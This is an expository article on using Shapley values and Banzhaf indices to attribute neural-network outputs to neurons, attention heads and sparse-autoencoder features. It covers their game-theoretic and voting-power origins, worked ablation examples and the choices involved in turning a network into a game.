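# Shapley values and Banzhaf indices for attributing neural network outputs to internal features and directions

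## Background: components, ablations and coalitions

Shapley values and Banzhaf indices score how much each member of a group contributes to what the group achieves together. Both belong to cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what sets of players can obtain by acting jointly. The Shapley value was first developed to measure what taking part in a game is worth to a player, and the Banzhaf index to support arguments in American lawsuits about voting rights. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, have since adopted both methods, treating parts of a network as the players. They switch off sets of parts, record how the output changes, and combine the results into one number per part.

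### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. The input might encode the pixels of a photograph, and the output might hold a score for each possible label. The layers compute intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the input, using weights that training has fixed and that stay the same for every input.

The neuron is the smallest component that people commonly score. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. In convolutional networks, long the standard type for images, the counterpart is the filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image and produces one number at each position. A filter applies the same weights at every position, so it makes sense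 to count it, with its whole map of outputs, as one component. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, use "neuron" and "filter" more or less interchangeably for this reason.

Most language models use a different architecture, the transformer. It keeps a vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every word or word fragment in the text. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Some of the updates come from attention heads, which move information from one word to another. For each position in the text, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to form a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The other updates come from layers of ordinary neurons, which work on one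 position at a time.

Neurons and heads are built into the network's architecture, but they don't necessarily correspond to meaningful features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a property such as "this text is in French" may depend on many neurons. Researchers therefore also work with directions. If x is the vector of activations at some point in the network and u is a unit vector in the same space, the coefficient x·u measures how much of x lies along u. Replacing x with x − (x·u)u removes the component along u and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. A single neuron is the special case in which u has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere.

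A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding directions in bulk. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. From x it computes a long list of coefficients a₁, …, aₘ, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and rebuilds x approximately:

x ≈ b + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ

Here b is a constant vector and m is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and holds down the number of coefficients that are active at once. Each direction uⱼ with its coefficient is an SAE feature, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as place names or closing brackets. The reconstruction leaves an error, though, and the list of features depends on how the researcher trained the autoencoder: a different m, or just another training run, gives a different list. With neurons the players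 come with the network. With SAE features somebody has chosen them. (In the rest of machine learning "feature" usually means an input variable, such as a pixel or a column in a table; "input feature" is the safer term for that.)

Scoring each component helps researchers decide which ones to inspect. Ghorbani and Zou complain that people tend to pick neurons ad hoc, sometimes at random, because a large network has far too many to inspect and there is no clear way to decide which deserve attention. Scores are also useful for repair, because someone who knows which few components are responsible for a biased prediction can try switching them off without retraining the network.

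### Switching parts off

Ablation means switching a component off to see what happens. The experimenter replaces the component's activation with something uninformative, such as zero or its average, and runs the rest of the network as before. Ghorbani and Zou use the average over a set of validation images. They leave all the weights unchanged because even a little retraining after every removal would take far too much computation. A better reason is that retraining would measure how well training can make up for the loss of a component, rather than what the component does in the existing network.

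Comparing two runs requires a single number, called the readout, such as accuracy on a test set or the margin by which the model scores the right answer above a particular wrong one. The simplest score for a component is its leave-one-out effect, which is the readout of the intact network minus the readout with only that component turned off.

Leave-one-out ablation takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it fails when components are redundant, which is common. Suppose two attention heads do the same job and either one suffices. Removing one doesn't change the readout, so each head gets a leave-one-out score of zero, even though removing both eliminates the behaviour.

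In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou switched off 20 randomly chosen filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier, and its accuracy did not change. Those filters may contribute nothing to accuracy, or other filters may compensate when they are removed. Removing components from an otherwise intact network cannot distinguish these explanations, because the potential substitutes are always on. To tell them apart, one has to measure the effect of removing the components when the substitutes are off too.

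### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

In game theory terms, the components are the players, and N is the set of all of them. A coalition S is any subset of N, and represents the components left on while the rest are off. The value function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), the readout when exactly the components in S are on. The intact network is the grand coalition, with value v(N), and ∅ is the empty coalition. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a survey of game-theoretic indices for explaining AI systems, follows the usual convention that v(∅) = 0. A network with every component in N off still produces some output, so the readout has to be adjusted to fit this convention, for example by measuring accuracy in percentage points above chance.

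With two components A and B there are four coalitions. For the interchangeable heads, with invented numbers, they look like this:

| Components on | Value function | Accuracy, points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| none | v(∅) | 0 |
| A only | v({A}) | 40 |
| B only | v({B}) | 40 |
| A and B | v({A, B}) | 40 |

The marginal contribution of a component i to a coalition S that does not contain it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the readout when i is turned on. Head A contributes 40 − 0 = 40 to the empty coalition and 40 − 40 = 0 to the coalition {B}. The leave-one-out effect is by definition the marginal contribution to the coalition of all other components, so for head A it is 0 and does not reflect the 40.

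Leave-one-out scores can also err in the opposite direction. If the two middle rows of the table were 0, the heads would work only as a pair. Removing either one would then lose all 40 points, so each would get a leave-one-out score of 40, and the scores would add up to 80 even though there are only 40 points to attribute. Ghorbani and Zou give a harder case, in which two neurons help when both are on or both are off but hurt when only one is on. The sign of each neuron's contribution then depends on whether the other is present.

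Each player has more marginal contributions when the game has more players. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through a game with three players who are worth 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together reach 18, players 1 and 3 reach 21, players 2 and 3 reach 23, and all three reach 25. Player 3 adds 14 on its own, 14 when it joins player 1, 12 when it joins player 2, and only 7 when it joins both. The leave-one-out effects of the three players are 2, 4 and 7, which sum to 13 out of a total of 25. Nearly half of the value is left unassigned because the players' contributions overlap, so each player adds less once the others are present.

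In a game with n players, each player has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the other players. Shapley values and Banzhaf indices are both averages of these contributions, but with different weights.

Economists encountered the redundancy problem before researchers began ablating neural networks. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a market in which some traders own one right glove each and others own one left glove each. A matched pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove for nothing, so a coalition's value in dollars is the number of pairs it can form. Suppose there are two right gloves and one left. If one owner of a right glove leaves, the remaining traders still have a pair, but if both leave, no pair remains. Leave-one-out therefore values each right glove at zero, as does a competitive market, where oversupply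 drives the price of right gloves to zero. Shapley's value instead assigns about 17 cents to each owner of a right glove and about 67 cents to the owner of the left one. The owners of right gloves receive less because either can replace the other, but they still receive something because a pair requires a right glove.

### Where the two indices come from

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Game theory assumes that players can evaluate any prospect in front of them, and Shapley wanted that to include the prospect of playing a game. He laid down three axioms and proved that only one way of assigning values satisfies them. His result is usually summarized as a way to divide a group's gains fairly, which is a natural reading because the players' values add up to what the whole group can win. By 1967 he was describing the value as a player's expected marginal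 worth to a coalition formed at random.

Voting power has a separate and messier history, which *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes as a series of reinventions. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, was thinking about how to divide votes in a world assembly such as the new United Nations. He assumed that everyone else votes at random, and measured a voter's power by how far the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. With three voters and majority rule, a voter wins three times out of four, so the excess is one quarter. Penrose also observed that the excess is always half the probability that the voter is decisive, meaning that the others' votes leave this one to settle the outcome. With three voters, the other two split half the time, so the probability of being decisive is one half and the excess is again one quarter.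 Hardly anyone took up the work, and Penrose's name barely appears in the mainstream literature on voting power until the late 1990s.

In 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the 1953 value to voting. The lawyer John Banzhaf took up the subject after the US Supreme Court ruled in the early 1960s that citizens' votes should count as equally as possible. Some legislatures hoped to comply by giving members votes of different weights. In *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, Banzhaf (1965) objected that a member's weight is not the same as their power. He proposed counting the combinations of votes in which the member could change the outcome by switching sides, which game theorists now call swings. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf (1968) applied the count to the Electoral College and concluded that a voter in New York State had 3.312 times the power of a voter elsewhere in the country.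 Some critics thought the decisive combinations were too rare to base a measure on, and Banzhaf replied that the strength of a rope is also measured at its breaking point.

Banzhaf gave every combination equal weight because nobody can say in advance which will occur. He added that the result describes the rules of the vote, not anyone's real chances in a given election. That caution applies even more to networks, because voters form different coalitions from one ballot to the next, while a network in ordinary use runs with all its components on. Every other coalition of components exists only when an experimenter creates it.

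Felsenthal and Machover argue that much of the later confusion came from treating two ideas of power as one. Shapley and Shubik's index measures a voter's expected share of a fixed prize. Penrose and Banzhaf wanted to measure a voter's influence over the outcome, and the total amount of influence is not fixed. In a committee of three under majority rule, a member is decisive in two of the four ways the other two can vote. Under unanimity, the member is decisive in only one of the four, when both of the others vote yes. The Shapley–Shubik index is one third under both rules, because three members in identical positions must split the prize equally. Anyone who scores the parts of a network faces the same choice between dividing a given output among them and measuring how much difference each one tends to make.

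The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices are comparable but not equivalent, as Pradeep Dubey and Shapley explained in 1979 in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. Banzhaf's index depends on the number of swings, while Shapley and Shubik's depends on the number of orders of joining in which a voter is pivotal. The two are similar enough that people keep mistaking one for a version of the other. Naudot and colleagues, for example, describe Banzhaf's index as a generalisation of Shapley and Shubik's to voters with unequal rights. That cannot be right, because Shapley and Irwin Mann had already applied the Shapley–Shubik index to the Electoral College, where states have unequal numbers of votes.

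Machine learning researchers adopted these ideas mainly to score inputs. In the feature-selection game that Rozemberczki and colleagues describe, the players are input features and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the features in S, so each coalition requires training a new model. Work of this kind was under way by 2007, and some of it used the Banzhaf index. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a family of methods that uses Shapley values to explain the predictions of an existing model. Other researchers soon treated individual training examples as the players.

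Research on attribution to internal parts dates back to at least 2004, when Alon Keinan and colleagues, who cited Banzhaf's 1965 article, published a paper on attributing functional contributions fairly in artificial and biological networks. Other researchers later used Shapley values to decide which neurons to prune from relatively small models. In 2020 Ghorbani and Zou made the calculation feasible for a large image classifier, Inception-v3, and put all 17,216 of its filters into a single game. They rejected the simpler option of treating one layer's neurons as inputs and applying an existing method, because it ignores interactions between neurons in different layers.

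## How the Shapley and Banzhaf indices weigh marginal contributions

A score has to reduce all of a component's marginal contributions to one number. The Banzhaf value weights them all equally, while the Shapley value gives more weight to contributions to very small or very large coalitions. The two values are usually close when there are only a handful of components, but with a thousand components they average over very different sets of experiments.

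### The two formulas

Let n be the number of components in the game, i one of them, S a coalition that does not contain i, and s the number of components in S. The Banzhaf value of i is

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

and the Shapley value of i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In both formulas, Σ sums over every coalition S without i, including the empty one, and v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the marginal contribution of i to S. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions, so the Banzhaf value is the ordinary average of i's marginal contributions. The factorial s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s, which is the number of ways to order s things, and 0! equals 1.

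The factorials come from counting orders. Suppose we switch the components on one at a time, in an order drawn at random from the n! possible ones, and record how much v changes when i comes on. Component i joins exactly the set S when the s members of S come before it, in any of s! orders, and the other n − s − 1 components come after it, in any of (n − s − 1)! orders. The probability of this is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in v when i comes on, taken over all orders.

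Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, write the Shapley weight as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size s that the other n − 1 components can form. Each size from 0 to n − 1 therefore gets a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With five components, for example, the empty coalition and the coalition of all four others each get a weight of 1/5, and each of the six coalitions of size two gets 1/30.

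Voting theorists have disputed what the orders mean. Napel's survey *Voting Power* (2017) motivates them with a story in which the keenest supporters of a proposal sign up first, so the last voter needed for a majority can extract concessions. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, call the idea that voters queue up in random order highly unrealistic and deny that the index depends on it. For networks, the orders are purely a device for averaging. Nobody supposes that components switch on one after another at random, and the orders need not follow the layers, so a filter in the last layer may come on before anything in the first.

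### A game with one essential component and two substitutes

In an example with three components, a, b and c, the readout is 1 if a given output appears and 0 if it doesn't. The output appears when a is on and at least one of b and c is on. This could happen if a passes along information that either b or c can supply. The table lists the four coalitions that a can join.

| Already on | Change in v when a joins | Banzhaf weight | Shapley weight |
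|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| b | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| c | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| b and c | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A change from 0 to 1 is a swing. Component a has a swing in three cases out of four, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. Component b has a swing only when a is on and c is off, so its value is 1/4. Component c has a swing only when a is on and b is off, so its value is also 1/4.

A component's Shapley value here is the fraction of the six possible orders in which the output appears when that component comes on. In the order a, b, c the output appears when b comes on, and in a, c, b it appears when c comes on. In the other four orders, b or c comes on before a, so the output appears when a comes on. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Component a scores lower than under Banzhaf because the Shapley weights give a third of the total to the empty coalition, and adding a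 to that coalition does not produce the output.

| Component | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| b | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| c | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 |

The leave-one-out effects happen to add up to 1 in this game, so they look like a complete division of the output. But they assign zero to b and c, even though removing both would eliminate the output.

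### The axioms, and what happens to the total

Game theorists usually justify an index by the conditions, called axioms, that it satisfies in every game. The *null player* axiom requires a score of zero for any component whose marginal contributions are all zero. *Symmetry* requires equal scores for two components if replacing one with the other never changes a coalition's value. *Linearity* requires that adding two value functions adds their scores, and that multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant. *Efficiency* requires the scores to add up to v(N), the value of the intact network relative to the empty coalition.

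Both indices and leave-one-out satisfy the first three properties, so these properties are a weak reason to prefer one method to another. Linearity is the most useful of the three in practice. Accuracy on a thousand images is the average of a thousand games, one per image, so a filter's score for accuracy is the average of its scores for the individual images.

The Shapley value satisfies efficiency, meaning that the components' values add up to v(N) − v(∅). This holds because the marginal contributions add up to that total in every order, and averaging over orders preserves the sum. Banzhaf values need not add up to the same total, and in the three-component game they sum to 5/4.

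For yes-or-no games, a less appealing replacement is that the Banzhaf values add up to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. The three-component game has five swings, so its values add up to 5/4, the sum in the table. Napel calls this condition artificial. He reports that Dubey and Shapley proved in 1979 that the Banzhaf index is the only one that meets it along with the null player axiom, a form of symmetry and a substitute for linearity. The substitute is necessary because the sum of two yes-or-no games can take the value 2, which a yes-or-no game cannot. It takes two voting rules and combines them in two ways, so that a coalition must win under both or needs to win under only one. A player's scores under the two combined rules must have the same sum as the player's scores under the two original rules. If the scores must instead add up to 1 and the other three conditions stay the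 same, the only possible index is Shapley and Shubik's.

A more natural property of the Banzhaf value is that if an experimenter switches components i and j only together, as a single component, that component's Banzhaf value is exactly βᵢ + βⱼ in any game. This is because βᵢ averages over cases with j on and cases with j off, and βⱼ does the same with i. In the sum, the terms with only one of the two on cancel, leaving the average of v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S). The Shapley value lacks this property. In the three-component game, the Shapley values of b and c sum to 1/3, but when b and c are merged, the resulting component is exactly as necessary as a, so it gets 1/2.

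The property does not hold for three components. Felsenthal and Machover give an example from the European Community's Council of Ministers in 1958, where France and Germany each had a Banzhaf value of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875. These add up to 0.8125, but the three voting as a bloc would have had 0.75. They conclude that voting power, unlike money, can't be pooled and counted.

### Raw and normalised Banzhaf values

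To get scores that add up to 1, people often divide each Banzhaf value by the sum of all the values. The result is the normalised Banzhaf index, which some authors call simply the "Banzhaf index". In the formula above, βᵢ is the raw Banzhaf value, which other authors call "absolute".

Normalising makes scores easier to compare within one game, but comparing normalised scores between games can mislead. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, all ten old members lost voting power by the raw measure. Ireland lost less than most, so its normalised index went up. Felsenthal and Machover warn that someone reading only the normalised figures would conclude that enlargement had made Ireland more powerful. Comparing a neuron's normalised score before and after adding more neurons to the game can lead to the same mistake. Napel adds that a normalised score can no longer be interpreted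 as a probability of being decisive.

Gaining a supporter can't make a vote fail, but switching on a network component can make a readout worse, so some scores can be negative. Negative scores can make normalised values misleading, as a small game from Naudot and colleagues shows. Three components produce a value of 0 when all are on, none are on, or only the first is on, and a value of 1 otherwise. The raw Banzhaf values are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Normalising divides each by their sum, 1/4, which gives −1, 1 and 1, so three modest effects now look as large as effects can be. If the raw values summed to zero, normalising would be impossible. The raw value is therefore safer to report for networks.

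### Dividends

The difference between the two indices is easier to see after splitting v into pieces called dividends. The dividend D(T) of a set of components T is the part of v(T) that appears only when every member of T is on. For a single component, it is v({i}). For a pair, it is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}), the amount by which their joint value differs from the sum of their separate values. For a larger set, it is v(T) minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside T. The dividends of all the sets contained in S add up to v(S).

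In the three-component game, each component alone has value 0. The pairs {a, b} and {a, c} each have dividend 1, and {b, c} has dividend 0. The full set has v = 1, and subtracting the dividends of the pairs leaves it a dividend of −1. This dividend is negative because b and c duplicate each other, so once a is paired with either one, adding the other does not increase the value.

Both indices share out each dividend equally among the members of its set. They differ in how much each member gets:

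- Shapley: D(T) / |T|
- Banzhaf: D(T) / 2^(|T| − 1)

Here |T| is the number of components in T. To see why, consider a game with only one dividend, in which v is D(T) when all of T is on and 0 otherwise. Components outside T are null players, the members of T are interchangeable, and efficiency requires the Shapley values to add up to D(T), so each member gets an equal share. For the Banzhaf value, a member changes v only when the other |T| − 1 members are already on. This holds for a fraction 1/2^(|T| − 1) of coalitions, which matches Napel's figure for members of such a game. Any value function is a sum of such games, so by linearity its scores are the sums of the scores in those games. The same argument proves that no other index can satisfy Shapley's axioms.

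For component a, the rule gives a Shapley value of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and a Banzhaf index of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. Leave-one-out also follows this pattern, giving every member of T the whole dividend, so a gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and b gets 1 − 1 = 0.

The two rules agree for single components and pairs. For three components, the Banzhaf shares add up to only three quarters of the dividend, and for ten they add up to about 2 per cent, because each component gets 1/512. If a behaviour occurs only when ten attention heads are all present, each head will have a tiny Banzhaf value but a Shapley value of a tenth of the total.

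### When the rankings disagree

This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose components a, b and c together add 12 points to a readout when all three are on and nothing otherwise, while component d adds 3.5 points whenever it is on. The intact network scores 15.5.

| Component | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (also b, c) | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| d | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

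A researcher inspecting the top-ranked component would start with *a* under Shapley and *d* under Banzhaf. Both calculations are correct. Removing *a* from the intact network has more than three times the effect of removing *d*, but in three quarters of the coalitions that *a* can join, it contributes nothing because *b* or *c* is missing.

Voting theorists rarely see the two indices rank voters in opposite orders. Napel explains that this can happen only if each voter is a better addition than the other to some coalition. It can't happen under a rule with fixed voting weights and a quota, because the voter with more weight is always at least as useful. He cites an eight-person example from Philip Straffin, in which a proposal needs the support of two chambers. In the first chamber, at least two of four members must agree. In the second, one member has two votes, three members have one each,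 and the proposal needs three votes. The Banzhaf value works out to 12/64 for a member of the first chamber and 11/64 for a one-vote member of the second. Their Shapley values are about 0.093 and 0.105, which reverses the order. The games used to analyze a neural network need not have fixed weights and a quota, and there is no general reason to expect the two rankings to match.

### The multilinear extension

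There is a single function from which both indices can be read off, along with leave-one-out. It is the multilinear extension, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced. Let each component i be on with probability xᵢ, independently of the others, and let f(x₁, …, xₙ) be the average value of v that results. Written out,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ v(S) · (product of xᵢ for i in S) · (product of 1 − xⱼ for j not in S)

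with the sum running over all coalitions. The possible inputs fill an n-dimensional cube. At a corner every probability is 0 or 1, only one coalition can occur, and f equals v for that coalition. Inside the cube f blends the values at the corners. A value of 0.5 for xᵢ means that i is fully on half the time, and it doesn't mean that anyone has halved the component's activation.

f is linear in each probability xᵢ when the others are fixed. Its slope in xᵢ is therefore its value when component i is certainly on minus its value when i is certainly off. This difference is the expected marginal contribution of i when each other component is on with its own probability.

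At the centre of the cube, all the probabilities are 1/2, so each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other players is equally likely, and the slope is the Banzhaf value.

On the diagonal from the all-off corner to the all-on corner, every component has the same probability p of being on. A particular coalition of s of the other n − 1 components then occurs with probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. Integrating this over p from 0 to 1 gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight, so a component's Shapley value is its average slope along the diagonal. Its slope at the all-on corner is its leave-one-out effect.

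For the game with a, b and c, and with x₁, x₂ and x₃ as their probabilities,

f = x₁(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃)

The slope for a is x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃, which is 3/4 at the centre and 1 at the all-on corner. It is 2p − p² on the diagonal, which averages 2/3. The slope for b is x₁(1 − x₃), which is 1/4 at the centre, averages 1/6 along the diagonal and is 0 at the all-on corner.

Multiplying out the formula for f also gives the dividends, which are the coefficients: 1 for x₁x₂, 1 for x₁x₃ and −1 for x₁x₂x₃. Taking the slope of a term with |T| factors in one of its variables leaves |T| − 1 factors. At the centre each remaining factor is 1/2, so the Banzhaf index gives each member of T the dividend times 1/2^(|T| − 1). Along the diagonal the remaining factors multiply to p^(|T| − 1), which averages 1/|T|, so the Shapley value divides the dividend equally among the members of T.

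### Fitting a sum to the game

Scores are most convenient when their sum predicts the network's output for a coalition. Few networks are additive, but each index gives the coefficients of the closest additive approximation, under its own definition of closest.

Suppose a formula predicts v(S) as a constant plus a coefficient for each component that is on, and least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors over coalitions. If all 2ⁿ coalitions count equally, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values. Liu and colleagues prove this for any v, whereas an earlier result covered only yes-or-no games in which adding members never turns a yes into a no. They code each component as +1/2 when it is on and −1/2 when it is off. For any two different components, the products of their codes sum to zero over all coalitions, so each coefficient can be fitted separately. The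 coefficient of i is then the average of v over coalitions with i minus its average over coalitions without i. Statisticians call this a main effect in experiments with many on-off factors.

The Shapley value solves a weighted version of the problem, known from work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988 and by Lundberg and Lee in 2017. The fit must be exact for the empty coalition and for the grand coalition, which builds in efficiency. Every other coalition, of size s, has its squared error multiplied by

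(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s among all n components. These weights are the Shapley kernel, and they favour coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 1,000 components, the coalitions that lack just one component have about 250 times the combined weight of all the coalitions of size 500. That doesn't contradict the equal totals for each size in the averaging formula, because here the weights apply to errors in predicting v(S), and there they apply to marginal contributions.

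In the game with a, b, c and d, the average value over all 16 coalitions is 3.25. The Banzhaf fit predicts 9.5 for the intact network, which scores 15.5, and −3 for the empty coalition, which scores 0. It is still the best additive description of a coalition picked at random. The Shapley fit matches the scores of the intact network and the empty coalition exactly but has larger errors elsewhere. It is probably the better fit for explaining the output of the intact network, but someone who wants to predict the effect of switching off a random half of the components should prefer the Banzhaf fit.

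### Which coalitions count in a large game

Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that power indices rest on statistical models of how people vote, although they look like mathematical definitions. Straffin stated the models behind the Banzhaf and Shapley values in terms that also apply to networks, and Napel summarizes them. In the first model, each component is on with its own probability, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The chance that component i changes the outcome of a yes-or-no game is then its Banzhaf value. In the second, all components share a single probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the chance that i changes the outcome is its Shapley value.

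Drawing a separate probability for each component is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each, since each probability averages 1/2 and the components are independent. A shared probability makes the components correlated. If many are on, the shared probability was probably high, so the next component is likely to be on as well. With a shared probability, two given components are both on a third of the time, compared with a quarter under coin tossing.

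In small games this difference matters little. In Napel's example of a five-member committee with voting weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a quota of 51, the largest member has a normalised Banzhaf index of 0.44 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.45. With many components, coin tossing mostly produces coalitions that contain about half of the other components. In a game of 1,000, component i can join a coalition of up to 999 others. Under coin tossing, the average size is 499.5 and the standard deviation is about 16, so roughly 95 per cent of coalitions have between 469 and 530 members, and only about one in ten billion has 600 or more. Under the Shapley weights, all sizes from 0 to 999 are equally likely, so coalitions of 600 or more receive 40 per cent of the weight. The leave-one-out effect, which measures only what happens when i is removed from the intact network, has a weight of 1/1,000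 in the Shapley value and 1/2⁹⁹⁹ in the Banzhaf value.

Suppose a network has 1,000 interchangeable components and an output that appears once enough of them are on. Each component's Shapley value is 1/1,000 wherever the threshold lies. If the threshold is 500, each has a Banzhaf value of about 0.025, for a total of about 25 times the output. If the threshold is 600, all the Banzhaf values together come to less than a millionth of the output. The components are equally necessary in both cases, but almost all coalitions have around 500 members, which is far from the threshold of 600. Naudot and colleagues describe the general pattern by scoring coalition sizes: Shapley weights each step from one size to the next equally, while Banzhaf gives more weight to sizes that can form in more ways.

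A flat Banzhaf profile in a large game can therefore mean that the components don't matter, or that the network has stopped working long before half of them are off. One way to avoid the second possibility is to stop using a fair coin. The weighted Banzhaf value switches each of the other components on with a chosen inclusion probability p:

βᵢ(p) = Σ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is the slope of the multilinear extension at the point p on the diagonal. Setting p to 0 gives the contribution of i alone, 1/2 gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, and 1 gives the leave-one-out effect. Averaging over all p gives the Shapley value. With 1,000 components and p = 0.9, the coalitions have about 899 members, give or take 9 or 10, so the value measures the effect of i in a network with about a tenth of its components missing. The choice of p can change how components rank. In the game with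 a, b, c and d, component a scores 12p² and d scores 3.5 for every p, so a ranks first whenever p is above about 0.54.

### The objection that real coalitions are not random

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether it is sensible to assume that people vote as if tossing coins. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this assumption against election results. If n people vote by tossing coins, the typical margin between two parties, as a share of the vote, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A voter in a state four times as large then has half the chance of breaking a tie, so if the state also has four times the electoral votes, its voters have twice the power. Banzhaf's conclusion that the Electoral College favours large states depends on this reasoning.

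They plotted the margins in every state for the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and fitted a curve proportional to a power of n. If voters chose by tossing coins, the power would be −0.5. The best fit was −0.16, so large states had only slightly closer elections than small ones. American legislative elections and European national elections also gave powers closer to 0 than to −0.5. They then took the presidential vote by congressional district, removed each year's national swing, and shuffled the districts among imaginary states. The best-fitting power became −0.494. The coin-tossing model therefore fails because events such as a recession or a scandal shift millions of voters in the same direction.

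The defence, which Banzhaf gave in the 1960s, is that such an index describes the rules and not behaviour. Felsenthal and Machover had set it out in full the year before. They define a priori voting power as the part of a member's power that comes from the decision rule alone, and they measure it behind a "veil of ignorance" about everything else. When the European Union gave its four largest members equal weights in 1995, nobody thought this would give them equal diplomatic skill or equal influence in practice. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which doesn't guarantee anyone equal success. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* offers some experimental support. Volunteers traded votes in supervised chat rooms, with most other political forces removed, and the study found that two standard indices reflected the power of a block of votes, while proportional weights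 did not.

Gelman and colleagues accept that a rule can be a priori, but they still require it to hold on average in the real world. Their logical argument, which is harder to answer, is that treating all voters alike does not require treating all combinations of votes alike. Votes can be correlated even when voters are perfectly symmetric, and the chance of being decisive can then fall as 1/√n, as 1/n or as anything in between. Ignorance about the voters therefore does not favor the coin-toss model over other symmetric models.

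The Shapley weights are an example of this. They treat every player alike, but the shared probability correlates the players' votes, so every number of yes-votes among the others is equally likely and the chance of an even split is 1/n. This is close to the election data. Gelman and colleagues excluded the Shapley–Shubik index from their criticism, however, because they regard it as a measure of how winners divide spoils.

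Neither side's argument transfers neatly to networks. There are no past elections to consult, and the veil of ignorance doesn't help much because we know that all the components are on in normal use. The experimenter picks the distribution of coalitions, and the score describes a component's average effect under that distribution. In a game of 1,000 components, a Banzhaf value measures what a component does when about half of the others are missing. It is a good guide to the intact network only if the component behaves similarly there.

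## How a neural network is turned into a game

A committee's voting rules determine which coalitions win, and so define the value function v. A neural network has no built-in value function, so the analyst has to choose what the components are, what "off" and "on" mean for them, which number to read from the output, and which inputs to use. Each of these choices changes v, and so can change every score computed from it.

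The details of an ablation can greatly change v(S), even for a single coalition S. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. To test one, they switch off everything outside it and compare the output with that of the intact network. This measures v(S) for one coalition, the circuit itself. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated this test on a much-studied circuit in GPT-2, a small language model. The circuit's task is to continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name Mary. The researchers who found it reported that it recovers 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. By changing only the details of the ablation, Miller and colleagues got results below zero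 and above 100 per cent. They also compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two had used the same method. Shapley and Banzhaf values average over many such measurements, but averaging doesn't remove differences caused by the method.

### The components

The players can be the network's layers, heads, neurons or SAE features. Naudot and colleagues warn that regrouping the players produces a new game, so scores from different groupings are not comparable. For example, a head's score in a game over heads can't be compared with a layer's score in a game over layers.

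Any part of the network that isn't a player stays on in every coalition, including the empty one. If only the attention heads are players, their scores measure what the heads contribute while all the neuron layers are working, and v(∅) is the readout with every head switched off and everything else left on.

A player can also be smaller than a head. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) sets up a game with three players inside one attention head: the queries, the keys and the values. The head uses the queries and keys to compute its weights over positions, then uses those weights to average the values. Each player is on when it has its activations from the original prompt, and off when it has those from a corrupted prompt that changes some crucial detail. There are only eight coalitions, so the Shapley values have a short exact formula.

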